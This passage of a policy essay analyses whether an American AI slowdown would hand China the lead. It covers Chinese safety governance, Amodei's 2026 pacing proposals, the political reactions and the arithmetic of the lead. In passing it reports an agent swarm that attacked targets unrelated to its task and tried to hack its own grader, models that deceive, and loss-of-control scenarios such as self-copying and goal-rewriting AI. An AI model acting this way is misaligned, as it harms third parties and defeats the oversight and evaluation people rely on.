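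A broader law that might have covered frontier risk has stalled. The State Council, China's cabinet, included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. A well-known draft from March 2024 was an informal proposal by experts that would have exempted some open-source models from many of its requirements, according to ChinaTalk. China's leaders seem to have decided that a general law could wait until they knew more about what it would cost the industry, which is also a worry for American opponents of regulation.

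These differences narrow the rebuttal but don't defeat it. SB 53 requires documents about a handful of models, while China requires tests and clearance for every major public chatbot. If China's rules didn't stop its developers from catching up, SB 53 probably won't stop American developers from staying ahead, especially since they have more money to spend on compliance. This reasoning doesn't apply to a law that would cap how capable a model can be.

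### What China does about frontier risk

China's policy on the most extreme dangers consists mainly of advice and promises. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, covers everyday problems such as biased data. It also warns that AI could help nonexperts build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that a future system might copy itself, acquire resources and try to take control from people. A second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its basic principles and put more emphasis on the risks of open-source models.

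Neither version is binding, but both are useful as evidence of what official experts think and as a source for later standards. Chinese regulators often use standards to turn general ideas into tests that companies have to pass. If TC260 added weapons or loss of control to its 31 risks, developers would have to test for them before every new filing. TC260 could make that change much faster than Congress could pass a law.

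In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, also signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers and be more open about their work. They face no fines for breaking these commitments, while large American developers can be fined under SB 53 for breaking their own.

China also has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The Carnegie Endowment traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began worrying about AI safety in the late 2010s. Its leading figures include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. But its relationship to the government is unclear, and it has nothing like the regulator's power over releases.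 It may matter more for cooperation with other countries. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on safety might succeed even if limits on development fail, and American scientists would need Chinese partners for it.

Some Chinese scientists have gone much further than the official documents. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yi Zeng, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, telling the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and long term. MIRI is an American research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for such statements, and a list of them can't show how many officials agree. The statements are still relevant, however. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI* argues that Xi Jinping does not dictate all of China's policy,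 and that scientists and advisers help to shape it.

Beijing's concern for safety conflicts most with its other aims over open models, because nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published. Xi nevertheless praised open source again in July 2026, and Xue Lan has told ChinaTalk that it "should be encouraged". Asia Society found that the heads of Chinese labs felt no pressure to stop publishing, though news reports suggested that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models. Such restrictions would keep some models off the internet, but their purpose would be to protect China's position rather than to prevent an accident.

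### "Development is paramount"

As of July 2026, Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow AI down, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). In September, it rejected Dario Amodei's plan for a slowdown, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. On December 2, several of China's most senior AI experts explained their own view at a forum in Hong Kong that Tsinghua University hosted with universities from Hong Kong and Singapore.

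Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount", according to a South China Morning Post report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026). He opposed restrictions that hold back AI "simply because of one concern or another" and wanted regulators to concentrate on making systems trustworthy. Gao would still restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, according to Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026), though the headlines left this out.

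Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to letting a few chief executives set the pace. He thought evidence and market forces should decide it, and suggested treating AI like civil aviation, where companies innovate under strict safety requirements. Those requirements are far stricter than California's or New York's rules for frontier models, because a regulator must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers.

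Others at the forum sounded more worried. Xue Lan, who moderated the panel, warned that the leading developers might not know in advance when a model would break through the limits they had set. The panelists agreed that the industry already had to deal with AI that helps build its successors. Harry Shum, who chairs the governing council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, said the question had moved from what AI can do to what it should do, and called for clear laws, responsibilities and practical standards, according to *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

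Gao and Gong's statements are better evidence than supporters of the China argument usually offer for the premise that Chinese developers would not slow down too. Neither man makes policy, but both are close to people who do, and their statements match the government's response. If American companies paused alone, Chinese companies would almost certainly continue.

It is harder to tell whether these experts would support a conditional pause. Those who reject a slowdown proposed by American rivals might think differently about one that Beijing had helped to write, but they have reason not to reveal a negotiating position on a public panel. Gao's exception suggests that talks could begin with AI that rewrites its own goals, since that is also what many American supporters of a slowdown fear most. The two governments would then need a way to detect such a system in time, but Xue doubts that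 even its developer could.

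## The September 2026 call to slow frontier AI

The slowdown that Gao and Gong opposed in Hong Kong was an American proposal that began with AI company employees. On July 28, 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter to the US government. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and later 1,171. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

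The signers wanted Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They accepted part of the reasoning behind the China argument, writing that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They concluded from this that everyone needed a way to slow down together, whereas opponents of a pause conclude that America should keep going.

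On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces posts in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward self-improving superintelligence. Two days later, about 100 million people had seen the posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon told Axios that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. Mills's *Scoop* (2026) reports that he gave up his equity to leave. He therefore no longer had shares to gain from exaggerating AI's dangers to make the products sound powerful, which skeptics often suspect AI employees of doing.

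Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed with his concerns the same day. Altman also said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 for safety reasons, as Duster (2026) reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call too, according to Axios. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed.

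### What Amodei asked for

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the July hack of Hugging Face. He described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

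He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. He expected that a slowdown giving them an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

He used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Training would not have to halt. Anthropic immediately committed to giving such evaluators the same access as employees, an idea borrowed from the supervisors regulators place inside banks. He wanted governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. The limits agreed among companies in democratic countries and the talks with authoritarian states were to be in addition to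 these measures.

Amodei kept the China argument's premise that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but he rejected its usual conclusion. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to Stan, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. If these controls slowed Chinese developers as much as pacing slowed American ones, the United States could be more careful and keep its lead. The formula for a delay needs one more term to cover this:

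lead afterward = old lead − delay × (1 − d) + time the controls cost China

Suppose pacing delays American developers by three months over a year, and d, the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress, is zero. To preserve the American lead, the controls would then have to delay Chinese developers by three months too, making them a quarter slower. In its May paper on 2028, Anthropic expected tighter controls to slow them by much more. But the lag at release has shrunk since January 2025 despite the controls, though smuggling and remote access may explain part of that.

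Amodei could slow Anthropic down, but only the government could tighten the chip controls, and Trump had loosened them. Without those controls, a slowdown would leave America exposed to the loss to China that opponents of a pause predict.

Bauschard considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks why Amodei treats model quality as decisive when manufacturing, energy and alliances also make a country strong. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, there would be little reason to assume the United States could still control it.

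### The answers in Washington

President Trump responded on September 13 at his golf resort in Ireland. He said that America was leading China and should stay ahead, and that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen. He conceded that "we can put guardrails". A day later, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (Chitwood, 2026) reported him saying that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president". He also called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). That is unlikely, because the push included a demand that America stop selling chips to China.

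House Speaker Mike Johnson made the China argument more directly. *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026), a Fox News story, reported that he rejected "some sort of emergency moratorium" on CNN the same Sunday because China would overtake the United States. But Amodei had explicitly said that he was not asking for a halt. Johnson also said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", an objection that would apply to almost any quick law, however light. He preferred that the companies meet with lawmakers and work out the right balance. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who leads a group called Humans First, told Fox that the country needed both to have guardrails and to stop China from winning, so she treated competition with China as a limit on the form of regulation but still supported having it.

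In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published by the British website UnHerd, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump and thought the president's instincts on technology were often correct.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's position is harder to classify. His most dramatic warning, that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, came on September 8, so it was not a reply to Amodei. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that he told Congress on September 15 that Chinese companies were distilling closed American models and that America needed more open-source models to compete. The next day he said the United States was open to discussing shared risks with China in talks that weekend,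 according to *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). By October 3 he was criticizing AI "alarmism" but conceding that more cooperation with China was desirable, according to *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026). Wanting to discuss shared risks with China is compatible with believing that losing to it would be catastrophic.

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them. He wrote that they should stop pretending they needed permission, and stop presenting their motives as purely altruistic when a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge lawsuits. His advice is hard to reconcile with the China argument. If a slowdown by the leading American developers would give China the lead, a presidential adviser should be trying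 to talk them out of it. Sacks may have expected other American companies to keep going, or he may have doubted that Amodei and Altman meant it.

Some critics of the plan made arguments that did not involve China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but did not trust the industry to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company loses less than its competitors if everyone slows down equally.

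### Beijing's reply, the summit and the accord

China responded on September 14, in remarks that Stan attributes to the commerce ministry and that appeared in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. The ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". It treated a chief executive's essay as if it were American policy, even though the American president had dismissed the essay the day before.

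The newspaper also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who follows telecoms policy, said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually require China's cooperation, but openly wanted to widen the American lead and restrict China's chips. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

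Xiang identified the main weakness in Amodei's plan. The chip controls are meant to protect the American lead during a slowdown, but they also make Beijing less likely to join one. Before limiting its own developers, a government would want to know whether the other side means to use the time to pull further ahead, and Amodei had said he hoped to preserve the lead. The ministry's reaction therefore shows that Beijing rejects a slowdown combined with chip controls. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing would reject an equal slowdown that left the controls unchanged or relaxed them.

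Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged on September 15 that global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident. Limited cooperation followed within weeks. Trump hosted Xi Jinping for a state visit later in September, and the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei praised the hotline and the White House for encouraging further cooperation. The hotline doesn't slow AI development, and it works only if each government chooses to report its own accidents, but the two countries would need a channel like this before they could manage anything more ambitious.

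On September 29, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Amodei wrote that the accord favored steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments are voluntary and concern oversight more than speed. Still, Trump had endorsed auditors for the companies he wanted to beat China, so he evidently didn't think audits would make them lose to it.

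### The November plan

In November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed a federal law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the overall pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei still wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

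Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Karpf's description of Anthropic's position makes the suspicion reasonable, and audits and evaluators cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one. But the wait would most restrict the developers with the strongest models, which in November were Anthropic and OpenAI. The charge is about competition among American companies, so it would be just as strong if China had no AI industry.

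Unlike most calls for a slowdown, Amodei's specifies a wait precisely enough to estimate its effect on the lead over China. The table treats 60 days as two months and 90 days as three, and assumes that the lead shrinks by the full length of the wait. The starting leads of four and eight months come from measurements of China's capability lag in 2026.

| Lead before the wait | Length of wait | Lead afterward if d = 0 | Lead afterward if d = 0.5 |
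|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 60 days | 4 − 2 × 1 = 2 months | 4 − 2 × 0.5 = 3 months |
| 4 months | 90 days | 4 − 3 × 1 = 1 month | 4 − 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 months |
| 8 months | 60 days | 8 − 2 × 1 = 6 months | 8 − 2 × 0.5 = 7 months |
| 8 months | 90 days | 8 − 3 × 1 = 5 months | 8 − 3 × 0.5 = 6.5 months |

The United States keeps its lead in every row, but in the worst row the lead is only one month. The lowest estimate of the newest Chinese model's lag was two months. With that lag and d at zero, a single 90-day wait would put China one month ahead.

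The table covers only one wait, but Amodei's rule would apply again each time a company built a much stronger model. With 90-day waits and d at zero, the second wait would use up a four-month lead and the third an eight-month lead. If d were 0.5, the four-month lead would last until the third wait and the eight-month lead until the sixth. How often the rule applied would therefore matter more than whether each wait lasted 60 or 90 days, and that would depend on how the law defined "much stronger". If only one model every two years qualified, the lead lost would be modest. If two a year did, a four-month lead might not last a year.

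But the table probably overstates how much each wait would delay progress. Researchers could keep working during a wait, with help from older models, and prepare the next training run. If half of the usual progress continued, a 90-day wait would cause a delay of only 45 days, and a four-month lead would shrink to two and a half months even with d at zero. A wait might also make up some of the lost time if it prevented an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

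The formula gives every month of lead the same weight, which is doubtful if AI is speeding up its own development. When progress accelerates, a two-month lead represents a bigger difference in ability than it used to, so the United States could lose months of its lead and still have a larger advantage in what its models can do. This is not reassuring in a self-improving loop, where even a brief Chinese lead might be decisive.

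### Would a slower America slow China?

Supporters of a slowdown often describe China as a fast follower, which would slow down too if American developers gave it less to copy.

Distillation is one way for Chinese companies to follow American ones. Bessent testified that Chinese companies distill American models, which helps Amodei's case more than the administration's, because the more those companies rely on distillation, the less America loses by slowing down. Bessent's remedy, more open-source American models, would also give Chinese developers more to learn from. Anthropic and the Stimson Center's Giulia Neaher give very different accounts of how much distillation has helped Chinese developers.

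Developers can also copy published methods, or learn from a rival's success that a method works, as DeepSeek may have done with R1 after OpenAI released o1. A slowdown would mean fewer such hints. But Chinese researchers have their own ideas, and they may need fewer hints from abroad as AI does more of the research. A Chinese developer with a good enough model could use it to work on a successor while American companies waited.

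The fast-follower argument also has a timing problem, because a follower can keep copying existing American work until there is none left to copy. A 90-day wait would barely affect a developer eight months behind, but a developer two months behind would have to start inventing for itself after about two months. Dependence on American work therefore does more to stop China from overtaking than to stop it from catching up. If the American lead were four months, for example, a six-month halt might let a developer that only copies catch up, but it could then go no further. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that copying becomes harder from the first day.

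That makes the d = 0 column the safer guide for short waits, though it may be slightly too pessimistic. A stronger model is a better teacher for students at every level, so Chinese developers would lose something immediately if American companies delayed their releases. Amodei's wait would not necessarily delay releases, because it restricts what a developer does with a model internally. If the developer sold the model, Chinese companies could distill it while the developer's own researchers were still waiting to use it.

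Chinese models have stayed behind American ones without falling far back. This fits both a follower that copies and an independent competitor with much less computing power, so the lag alone doesn't show how much China depends on American progress. A better test would be whether Chinese progress speeds up a few months after American progress does. American models improved unusually fast between June and November 2026. If China's dependence is high, its models should make a similar jump by mid-2027. If they don't, the fast-follower argument will look much weaker.

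Chinese developers also depend on foreign chips, but an American slowdown would not reduce their supply, and might even increase it if American companies bought fewer. Washington could deliberately slow China by restricting its access to chips, which is why Amodei asked for controls as well as pacing. But China's dependence on chips is no reason to expect it to slow down without those controls.

### Would Beijing reciprocate, and could anyone check?

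Almost everything Chinese officials and experts said in late 2026 suggests that China would not follow a voluntary American slowdown. China might still negotiate a joint one, though the two countries would want different versions.

A limit on the rate of progress, such as a fixed wait between generations, would apply equally to both countries and leave America ahead. A cap on capability, such as a ban on any model stronger than today's best, would let China catch up to the cap and then hold both countries there. The 2023 letter proposed something close to a cap. China therefore has reason to prefer a cap, and the United States a rate limit. A treaty that preserved a permanent American lead would require China to agree to stay behind. A deal might have to include relaxed chip controls or shared safety research.

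The two sides would also have to check each other's compliance. Frontier training takes thousands of chips in data centers that are hard to hide because they use enormous amounts of electricity. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell what the chips are doing, because a data center training a forbidden model may look like one answering customers' questions. Amodei's wait would be even harder to check, since a company could violate it by giving its own finished model a research task internally.

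Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about the pace of AI development. They could work well inside American companies, where courts and journalists provide a second check. Extending them to China would put foreign inspectors inside DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Chinese or neutral ones inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The American and Chinese governments now treat these companies as strategic assets and would worry about spying. Amodei acknowledges that verification is difficult and promises only an attempt at coordination, "to the extent this is possible".

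Toda, a peace research institute, argues in a response to Amodei that coordination among democracies is not enough for risks of this size. It proposes a United Nations process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability. It also proposes inspection methods, based on decades of arms control, that work between rivals who don't trust each other. A body with broader legitimacy than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them. Arms control is relevant because the United States and the Soviet Union verified treaties while each expected the other to cheat. But missiles are easier to count than research tasks, and the United Nations usually moves more slowly than AI companies.

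### The conditional-pause reply

Many people who want a pause say that the China argument is an objection to a unilateral pause, which they don't propose. PauseAI wants a treaty that China would have to sign, and *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an international effort. When Johnson said that China would overtake the United States during a moratorium, he assumed that China would not be pausing too. A pause conditional on China's participation would preserve the American lead as long as both countries kept their word.

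This is a good reply to Johnson, but it doesn't cover every proposal. Amodei's limits on companies in democratic countries and his November law would both start without China. Because the treaty does not exist yet, anyone who defends those measures has to argue that they would reduce the lead only slightly or that chip controls would make up for the loss.

Opponents of a conditional pause reply that it will either never begin or not last. If it never begins, the United States loses no ground to China, so the fear that China will win is no reason to oppose asking for one. Opponents can still object that asking is futile, and that campaigners who think disaster is near may lose patience and demand a unilateral pause instead. That worry is fair, but it gives Washington no reason to refuse to negotiate.

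The fear that a pause would break down is more serious. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, each on the understanding that the others would too. After nearly three years, the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a large series of tests, and the United States was testing again within about two weeks. A secret training run, however, might not be as easy to detect as a nuclear explosion.

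How much America would lose to a cheater depends on how long the cheating stayed hidden and how long American developers then needed to get going again. With d at zero, the lead survives if:

old lead > time to detect the cheating + time to restart

If China cheated from the first day, inspectors took three months to notice, and American developers took another month to restart, the United States would lose four months of its lead. An eight-month lead would shrink to four months, a four-month lead would disappear, and a two-month lead would become a two-month deficit. Better inspections would reduce this loss and so help in the same way as a longer lead. A government that wanted the option of a joint pause would therefore have reason to fund them before negotiations began. The July signers asked Washington to do something close to this.

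In early December, Amodei said that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*. He doubted that such an agreement would last, and preferred a combination of national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation. The chip controls and distillation limits would leave China worse off if an agreement broke down, because it would have fewer chips and fewer American models to copy, but they would also give Beijing less reason to sign.
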